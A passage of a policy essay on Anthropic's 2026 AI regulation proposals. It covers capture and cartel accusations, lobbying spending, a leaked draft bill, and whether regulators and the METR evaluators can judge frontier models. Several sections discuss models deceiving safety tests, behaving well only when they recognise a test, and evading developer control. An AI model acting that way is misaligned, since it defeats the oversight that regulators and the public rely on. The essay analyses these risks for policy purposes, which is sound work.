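Even a waiting period that preserves the order of the companies could hurt the leader. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading company can use its AI to extend its lead, and a waiting period weakens that effect. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. On this reading, Amodei is asking the government to restrict the activity his company's future depends on, which would be an odd rule for a firm to seek for its own benefit.

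Anthropic tells investors that its proposals could hurt it. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes its warning that approaches it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors." Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, reports its further warning that tighter rules in the West could let rivals in less regulated countries develop faster. These warnings are some evidence against the regulatory capture argument, since a company can be sued for misleading investors, but the evidence is weak. Lawyers fill such documents with every danger they can think of, because leaving one out is riskier than including it, and a list of risks doesn't include the corresponding benefits.

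Parekh, citing Reuters, writes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the November essay. The rise fits the capture argument, since shareholders who expected the rules to protect the company would have bought. But the essay also announced a delayed model, large transfers of staff and better security, and shares move for other reasons, so one morning's trading is not enough to tell why they rose.

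### The charge that pacing is a cartel

Sacks made a more specific accusation about the September essay, which Erickson quotes in The Patriot Post. He said the companies wanted antitrust law set aside "so you can form a cartel." A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to restrict production or keep prices up, so that all of them earn more than they would by competing. Pacing uncomfortably resembles this, because the companies would agree to improve their products more slowly, and each could spend less on development while selling its current models for longer. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." He meant that no company would have to fall behind by being careful, but cartel members also value the assurance that they won't fall behind one another by holding back.

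The November essay changes the proposal from a private agreement to a law that Congress would pass and an agency would enforce. This would not entirely reassure a follower of Stigler, because Stigler thought industries often wanted the state to enforce prices they could not maintain themselves. Amodei wants binding rules because one defector could undo everyone else's restraint, just as a cartel collapses when one member cheats.

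Still, an agreement to protect the public from a dangerous product has the same weakness, so the resemblance does not show whether this is a cartel. A cartel would want to limit sales or prices, but Amodei's principles leave companies free to cut prices and to sell approved models to as many customers as they like. His preferred capability thresholds let a company advance as soon as its safeguards are good enough, so a firm that found a cheaper way to make models safe could overtake Anthropic. The agreed "limits on the rate of unchecked progress" in the September plan were much closer to what Sacks described.

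Erickson also thought it suspicious that the September essay did not mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so would cost a large company more. By Erickson's test, Amodei's support for liability in November is modest evidence against the capture theory, because he mainly asks to preserve liability that companies already face.

### Evidence from other industries

The best-studied recent case of costly technology regulation is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from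 the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted in advertising, which regulators scrutinized most.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of available apps to the law, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Both studies rely heavily on comparing the market before and after the law, which makes it hard to rule out every other cause, but the changes were large and coincided with the law.

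Peltzman sees the same pattern in older rules. Established drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective more easily than small innovators can. He also says many smaller banks left the market because of the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. But the number of small US banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the reforms cannot be the whole explanation.

These cases support the claim that costly rules tend to favor large firms. They apply poorly to Amodei's proposals, because data protection law covers almost any business that handles personal data, including a one-person app developer, while his rules would cover a handful of the best-funded companies in the world. The drug industry is a closer comparison, since drug companies need approval before they can sell a product. It also shows why a legislator might accept some loss of competition, since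 few people would abolish drug testing to help small laboratories.

Regulation does not always favor the largest firms. Stigler found that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Congress could also write an AI law that favors small developers, who are sympathetic constituents.

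### What a motive proves

Even if Anthropic would gain from a rule, that would not make the rule harmful, just as closing bars on Sundays was a good or bad policy regardless of what bootleggers earned. Arguments that others can check, such as whether outside testing finds dangerous behavior, can be judged without trusting Amodei.

Amodei's motive does matter where people have to take his word. If he stands to profit from strict rules, his testimony is weaker evidence for them, though it is not evidence against them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that strict rules are needed or unnecessary. A chief executive with nothing to gain might call for them 60 percent of the time if they were needed and 10 percent of the time if they were not. Hearing that call should raise the legislator's confidence that the rules are needed from 50 to about 86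 percent. An executive who would profit might call for them 90 percent of the time if they were needed and 60 percent of the time if they were not, so the same call should raise the legislator's confidence only to 60 percent.

Self-interest is a reason to discount opponents' arguments too. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown might leave unsold, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Costly actions by either side are better evidence of sincerity than words, so Anthropic's delay of its next model counts for more than its essays. But a company might also accept a six-week delay to gain influence over a law that will last for decades.

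Suspicion of Anthropic is most useful when legislators apply it to particular clauses. They could set the threshold relative to the frontier, so that it does not gradually come to cover small companies, and refuse to exempt existing models. They could let the government choose the evaluators, which would address Sacks's complaint that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. They could also charge for oversight in proportion to revenue. At the rate Anthropic would pay in the earlier illustration, the small developer's bill would fall from $10 million a quarter to about $12,000.

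## Anthropic's lobbying and its leaked draft bill

Anthropic's private requests to Congress are better evidence of its intentions than its commercial motives are. In October 2026, a draft AI bill that the company had given to congressional offices leaked. The draft was weaker on several points than the law Amodei proposed in November. AI safety advocates were angry that Anthropic had asked for too little, whereas critics on the right more often complain that it spends heavily to get more regulation.

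### Spending on lobbying and elections

Companies must disclose their federal lobbying expenses every quarter. Anthropic began lobbying in March 2024. Its spending has grown quickly, but Meta still spends about three times as much.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.36 million | $0.56 million | $8.0 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million | $7.1 million |
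| April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.20 million | $5.99 million |

The most recent row comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), in which the political reform group analyzed federal filings. For the two earlier quarters, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* gives the totals for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios (2025) and Fortune (2026) give Meta's. Anthropic's total for April to June 2026 was more than double its total a year earlier, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), so it must have spent less than $1 million in that quarter of 2025.

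Nvidia spent $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, less than Anthropic. In all of 2025, Nvidia spent almost $5 million, compared with just under $3 million for OpenAI and $26.3 million for Meta, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's (2026) *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the combined total for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia in that quarter at about $7.5 million, up 61 percent from a year earlier. POGO's totals are higher than Issue One's, so subtracting Issue One's figures from POGO's would not give Anthropic's share.

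These are small sums for Anthropic, whose second-quarter lobbying cost about 0.02 percent of its revenue. Stan writes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement, but the filings don't show which positions they took. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline and hurried to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some of that quarter's record spending may therefore have gone toward getting its products back on the market.

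Anthropic has spent far more on elections. It gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. That is about 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Separately, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.)

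Other AI companies have paid for campaigns too. Nearly a year before the midterms, the largest technology companies were "growing their war chests," according to Minkin (2025). In a Manhattan race between two Democratic state legislators, Alex Bores and Micah Lasher, groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million to help Bores. Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, attacked Bores, and Lasher won. But Public First Action had spent little of its money by mid-September, so the $40 million overstates Anthropic's effect on the midterm campaign up to then.

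Earle reports in the New York Post that some lawmakers see a power grab disguised as concern for safety. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told him that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors." But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO when discussing the industry's spending that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Anthropic's donations show that he exaggerated, but the draft bill shows much more than they do about what kind of regulation the company wants.

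### What the draft bill contained

Politico published the draft on 16 October, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company had written it to put its proposals into legislative form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic had released those proposals in June as its Advanced AI Framework.

The draft was 37 pages long and unfinished, with an empty section for findings, three possible titles and blanks for the penalties. It was marked as last edited on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's September essay. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. David Sacks criticized the draft's threshold. The draft also contained a revenue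 test of $500 million, and its main duties fell on the biggest developers, which would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other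 agency or official could suspend a model.

The draft would have preempted state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, which make up much of what state laws on frontier models cover. States would have kept their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection, civil rights and how companies use AI.

### Why safety advocates objected

Most critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's text much weaker in two respects. First, evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any standard or obtaining a license. Since AI companies would also choose and pay the evaluators, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would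 compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The draft did forbid payment that depended on the result, but a company could still decline to rehire an evaluator whose verdict it disliked.

The second weakness was the court procedure. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

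This one-sided test would favor the largest companies most. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $8 billion every 45 days. If a single model accounted for an eighth of that, suspending it for 45 days could cost about $1 billion, as much as the damage that the draft required before the government could act.

Anthropic's draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would both have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Trahan's later revision of the act would leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft went further than the July version by also stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder for courts to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law.

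The draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change. But Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including good provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

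The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's published positions. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advances. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay that accompanied the framework, Amodei proposed that a government agency, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects, evaluate frontier models. He compared the models to airplanes, whose makers have to show that they are safe before anyone flies in them. The leaked draft reversed that burden of proof by letting a model stay in use until the government showed a court that it was imminently dangerous. The spokesperson's description of the draft as the June proposals in legislative form was therefore inaccurate on some of the most important points.

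### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft on 18 October. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that congressional offices working on AI had wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill. He said Anthropic gave a few of them a draft that did not include everything the company wanted. The ideas in Amodei's September essay in particular, he said, were so new that Anthropic was still deciding whether and how to turn them into law.

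Mowshowitz accepts that nobody circulates an ideal bill. But he objects that, because a draft anchors negotiations, offering this one showed that Anthropic would be roughly content with a weak law.

Cimino defended preemption as a trade in which Congress overrides state law only in return for a federal standard that is generally stronger and broader. He cited the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not restrain regulation. But he conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

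In his two examples, a nuclear plant needs a federal license to operate, and a high-risk medical device generally needs federal approval before it goes on sale. The leaked draft would have taken powers from the states without creating a comparable federal check in return. Mowshowitz makes the same objection, writing that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had always set as its condition.

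Cimino and Mowshowitz disagree most about the government's power to block a model. Cimino compared the court procedure to emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals, and argued that the power to halt a model is substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. He added that the government would keep its export controls and national security powers. Mowshowitz replied that frontier AI could do irreversible harm, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. He noted that even in workplace safety, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

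Anthropic had recent experience of what Cimino feared, since the government had forced its models offline in June. Mowshowitz also takes the danger of abuse seriously, but he argues from that episode that the government can already stop a model in practice, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion," and that a formal power companies could quickly challenge in court would be an improvement. This is a better answer to arbitrary government than the draft's, which would have made the new, regulated procedure hard to use while leaving in place the export controls that had hurt Anthropic.

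Cimino's argument was stronger on the damage and casualty thresholds, which came directly from California law. He said it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz agreed that they had always been a compromise, but argued that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had since strengthened the case for lower thresholds. Copying the numbers also changed their function. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, so its thresholds can be high without preventing the government from acting, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to determine when the government could act.

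Amodei had his own exchange with Calvin in October. Amodei later said that he had not read the draft bill and that it went too far on state laws, according to the news aggregator Digg. If he had not read it, the draft is weak evidence of what he wanted, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists thought was worth requesting. Congressional staff negotiate with those lobbyists, so it matters whether the lobbyists now ask for what Amodei's November essay proposes.

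### How the draft differs from the November essay

| Issue | Leaked draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risks | Sets a federal minimum and lets states go further "in most areas" |
| Blocking a model | A court decides whether the risk is imminent and large enough | The government decides whether the risk is unacceptable, and can also stop training and internal use |
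| Evaluators | Certify themselves and assess models every 180 days | Government agencies or licensed organizations test models, and embedded evaluators work inside companies continuously |
| Speed limit | None | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first |
| Liability | Keeps state common law on liability | Keeps tort liability, even for companies that comply with the statute |

The two roughly agree only on liability. Their difference on evaluators is large because AI companies can now build models quickly. A developer that finished a new model every two months could produce three between assessments held 180 days apart, while an embedded evaluator would see each one during training.

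The gap on blocking and state laws is harder to measure, because an essay doesn't have to specify everything a bill does. Legislators could define an unacceptable risk using the same thresholds of $1 billion and 50 casualties. A law could also leave most areas of AI law to the states, as the leaked draft did, and still override them on the subjects that matter most for frontier models.

### Bad faith, a change of mind or a negotiating draft

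One explanation for the gap is that Anthropic is acting in bad faith, calling for strict rules in public while working for lenient ones in private. The draft's secrecy and its departures from the June proposals fit this explanation. But Anthropic has also openly supported strong rules when competitors opposed them. It backed a Massachusetts AI safety bill alongside Encode, Calvin's organization, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. A company that only pretended to want regulation would have had little reason to back the bill. Private requests after 30 November to weaken the provisions that Amodei's essay supports would be stronger evidence of bad faith.

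Anthropic may instead have changed its mind. In the two months between the draft's last edit and the November essay, the company faced the backlash, METR reported how much AI was speeding up its research, and Democrats won Congress. A change of mind in those months could explain the new position on state laws, but it cannot explain why the draft left out pacing, because Amodei had already called for pacing and embedded evaluators before the last edit. If Anthropic has changed its mind, the revised text that Cimino promised should match the essay even on points where no legislator is pressing for it.

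A negotiating draft would have aimed at what the old Congress might pass. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources saw only one viable AI safety bill before 2027, from Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. A bill that needed Republican votes would probably have needed some preemption, as Cimino's statement implies. The self-certifying evaluators fit this explanation less well, since a negotiator usually opens with more than the minimum. Earlier versions of the draft, or notes showing which concessions were for which offices, would support this explanation.

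Anthropic probably included preemption for bargaining purposes and the court procedure because it feared the executive branch. Hashim likewise sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a "capricious" administration that had targeted it. That motive is self-interested, but Anthropic could still have been sincere about wanting regulation. Its request for a stronger law now that Democrats are taking control could reflect either a change of mind or a shift in bargaining position. An offer from Trump to sign a bill in exchange for broad preemption would help distinguish the two, because Anthropic would refuse if it had changed its mind but might accept if it had only been bargaining.

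The draft gives only limited support to the conservative charge that Anthropic wants regulation in order to exclude its rivals. Anthropic would benefit most from an agency that could refuse permission to competitors, but the bill would have made that power very hard to use against any company, and would have let rivals choose lenient evaluators. The low computing threshold lends the charge some weight, but the revenue test would have spared most small companies the main costs. If Anthropic was seeking an advantage, it was mostly freedom from government interference, which its largest competitors would also have gained.

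## Whether government can be trusted to judge AI models

Under Anthropic's leaked draft, only a judge could have blocked a model. Amodei's November essay proposes giving the government that power, guided by the findings of outside evaluators. Critics on the right doubt that officials know enough to use that power well, expect politicians to turn it against companies they dislike, and think the evaluators are too close to Anthropic. Each of these objections could be right even if Amodei is entirely sincere.

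### Do regulators know enough?

Geoffrey Douglas begins his column in The Patriot Post by remarking that Amodei does not trust AI companies to regulate themselves but apparently trusts the federal government to do it for them. He then quotes Amodei's September essay against him. Amodei wrote there that "more intelligent models are more capable of deceiving tests," and may look aligned while hiding serious problems. He also admitted that "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models." Douglas's reasoning is roughly this:

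1. The people who build frontier models cannot reliably tell whether the models are safe.
2. Government officials almost certainly understand the models no better.
3. An agency would therefore have no sound basis for its safety standards, and should not be able to stop a company for failing to meet them.

Amodei concedes that the builders are uncertain. The claim about officials is probably true of most people now in government, but it matters less because specialists with access to a company's internal data would do much of the judging. Such specialists have already found mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample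 size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

METR disagreed with the company again that month. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders can evidently notice things that a developer has missed or played down, but a government agency may not be able to hire such people. Karpf keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, about twice what most federal pay scales allow.

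Another problem with Douglas's conclusion is that if nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the company that built it can't either, so its judgment is no more reliable than the government's. Someone still has to decide what happens to the model in the meantime. Douglas objects that officials could stop a company without showing that its model was an imminent danger, but governments treat new airplanes and medicines the same way, and Amodei deliberately compared AI to both.

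Douglas thinks the comparisons fail because the government has spent decades studying why airplanes crash and what drugs do to people. The government has that research now, but Congress began regulating aviation without waiting decades for it. In 1926, less than a quarter century after the Wright brothers' first flight, Congress told the Commerce Department to license pilots and certify aircraft. Regulators continued to approve designs they did not fully understand. British officials certified the Comet, the first jet airliner, without realizing how quickly repeated pressurization would weaken its metal cabin. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, and investigators found the cause by pumping water in and out of a fuselage until it split.

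American officials could also keep new drugs off the market before they had the best method for judging them. In 1937 an American company sold an untested liquid antibacterial drug made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The randomized trial, now the standard way to learn what a drug does, became established only after a British trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948.

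So a regulator does not need to understand a technology fully before it starts regulating. But aviation and drug regulators learned largely from accidents that killed dozens or hundreds of people, and Amodei is worried about accidents far too large to learn from in this way. Those regulators also had more time to learn. Lawfare criticizes many state and federal AI proposals for treating AI as a static, uniform technology, when future models may not fit current definitions. A standard for metal cabins stays useful for several generations of airliner, while a test for frontier models could be obsolete within a year.

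The more serious difference is in what regulators can measure. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has a certain side effect, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000 (the general rule is three divided by the number of patients). Running an AI model costs far less than enrolling a patient, so testers could run one three million times. If it never misbehaved, they could rule out a rate above about one in a million with the same confidence, but only if the tests resembled ordinary use. A drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well only there, in which case three million clean runs would prove very little. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that evaluators were struggling with this problem.

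Regulators have previously dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced pollution only during laboratory emissions tests. In 2014, university researchers measured exhaust on the road and found that the cars polluted more there than in the laboratory. This suggests that evaluators should watch models in ordinary use inside the company, as Amodei's embedded evaluators could. The method is less reliable for AI, because a car pollutes on every trip, while a model might misbehave only on rare occasions when it had something to gain.

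Deception is mainly a problem for tests of alignment. Tests of capability are easier to interpret, at least when they find a dangerous ability, because a model that breaks into a well-defended test network has shown that it can. They are less informative when they find none. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that such tests set a lower bound on what safeguards must cover, because testers cannot know how far a model's abilities go beyond those it has demonstrated. Officials may even have an advantage over companies on biological weapons and cyberattacks, since governments hold secret information about both. Douglas's objection is therefore strong against a regulator who certifies that a model is aligned, but much weaker against one who stops a model after it has shown a dangerous ability.

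An unreliable test can still be worth using if the disasters are large enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 new model in 50 would cause a disaster, and that testers catch 80 percent of those models but wrongly flag 10 percent of the safe ones. They would block about six safe models for every dangerous one. If each mistaken block cost $1 billion, a plausible price for suspending a leading model for 45 days, the tests would save more than they cost if the average disaster cost more than about $6 billion. If deception cut the share caught to 20 percent, that threshold would rise to about $25 billion, still far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in Amodei's botnet scenario. But if testers caught only 10 percent of dangerous models, they would do no better than chance, and an official seal of approval might make companies and customers less careful.

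Amodei once used a version of this argument. In the June essay accompanying Anthropic's policy framework, he noted that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He had therefore thought in 2023 and 2024 that detailed safety laws would probably miss the real dangers, and Anthropic went on to support laws that only required disclosure. He now believes the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, but the methods for detecting them have not matured as much. Anthropic (2026) conceded in the framework that the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "is young."

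### Could officials abuse the power?

Detailed rules for AI go out of date quickly, so a workable law has to leave officials some discretion. Tosin Akintola argues in Reason that they would misuse it. He points out that Amodei never defines the "unacceptable risk" that would let the government block a model, and that the Trump administration has already made "arbitrary, secretive judgment calls" against AI companies, including Amodei's own. He infers that a formal power to block models would become another way to punish companies the government dislikes.

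The dispute he has in mind began in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. Anthropic sued and won temporary relief in March. In June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take its models offline. In late August, Reason reported, a judge found that the administration's clampdown on Anthropic violated the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing speech.

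This is good evidence for Akintola's premise, and it makes the danger hard to dismiss as hypothetical. The company now asking for the law disagreed with the government in public, the government retaliated, and a court said it had.

Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" as a safeguard but gives no details. In American law, such a process usually requires an agency to apply a published standard, give reasons based on a written record, and defend them in court if the company appeals. It would probably have made no difference in 2026, because the administration used its powers over government purchasing and exports rather than an AI safety law. The procedures in a new law would not automatically apply to those powers.

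The purchasing law behind the supply chain label already required officials to put their findings in writing and to conclude that no milder measure was reasonably available, but they still used it against Anthropic. Export controls have even fewer safeguards because Congress has exempted them from most of the ordinary rules on administrative procedure and judicial review. To prevent a repeat, a new law would have to limit these other powers as well, for instance by forbidding officials to use export controls to take a model away from American customers after it had passed its safety tests. Amodei has not proposed this, and a president would be reluctant to sign such a law.

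A defined process might still limit abuse of the new power, depending on how Congress wrote it. In June, Amodei wanted to limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government would have had to consider an outside assessment before acting, and he asked for protection against "political favoritism." The November outline also has testers look for other major national security risks. If the same wording defined the grounds for blocking a model, the safeguard would be considerably weaker, because national security was also the stated reason for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. An official with a grudge could more easily claim a vague threat to national security than get independent biologists to find that a model helps people make a pathogen.

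The choice of agency matters for the same reason. All three main bills in Congress would place the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls and whose head the president can fire at will.

Even good procedures have trouble preventing two kinds of abuse, delay and unspoken threats. Anthropic waited about six months from the start of the dispute for the August ruling, and Amodei considers even six weeks a very substantial delay. A company could lose its market position before it wins its appeal, so a deadline for the court may protect it better than a long list of procedural rights. Unspoken threats are hard to challenge. A developer that needs approval for every new frontier model has a reason to avoid criticizing the government, but if officials never refuse approval, a court has nothing to review. Blocking a model during training would also be less visible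 than blocking a release, since customers would not notice its absence.

Akintola's evidence does not, however, show that companies are safe from political pressure without Amodei's law, since the administration forced models offline when no such law existed. Mowshowitz concluded from the same events that a formal power with quick access to the courts would be better than the improvised one. He is right if the new procedure replaces the old powers for the purposes it covers. But if Congress adds it to them, a hostile administration would have another way to pressure companies, and Akintola would be right. The November outline does not say which Congress should do. Anthropic warned in June against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power," but that warning would have no legal force unless the bill included such a limit.

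### Are the evaluators independent?

Akintola also doubts the people who would inform the government's decisions. He says METR has significant ties to Anthropic and complains that the company censored METR's work. The headline of Strom's HotAir column suggests a similar suspicion. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks questioned METR's independence in September. Critics with very different politics share these doubts.

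METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a research center that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. He adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

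The financial ties are weaker. METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic, though the company gave it free use of its models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But in such a small field, money can still reach evaluators indirectly. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue as donations from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The gifts came without conditions, and Transluce discloses them voluntarily, but an evaluator could still hesitate to publish something that would hurt the share price its donors' wealth depends on.

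Gyges's point about staffing can be checked against METR's November assessment. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of work by one person, and they held about fifteen interviews. On 15 October, two weeks before that work ended, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, although the company could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

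Those redactions are the most concrete part of the complaint. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The agreement let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk freely, disclose that redactions had occurred, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

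Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

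Amodei asked for evaluators to see what employees see, not for the evidence to be published. METR did see the evidence, so Akintola is wrong to treat the redactions as proof that Anthropic ignores its own advice. Drug regulators also read trade secrets that they never publish. Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how it speeds up research would help its rivals do the same, which would work against pacing. But Anthropic, the company being examined, decides what to remove, and the public has to trust METR's judgment. METR's independence therefore matters far more than it would if everyone could check the evidence.

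METR's record gives some reason to trust it. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presented the review as a challenge to the report's methodology.

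An evaluator that Anthropic controlled would be very unlikely to have written this a few days before the company filed to go public. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low, both in October and in its November review of automated research, so its willingness to say that a model should be stopped remains untested. Redaction can also hide problems from the public. In the October review, examples missing from the public version of the risk report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

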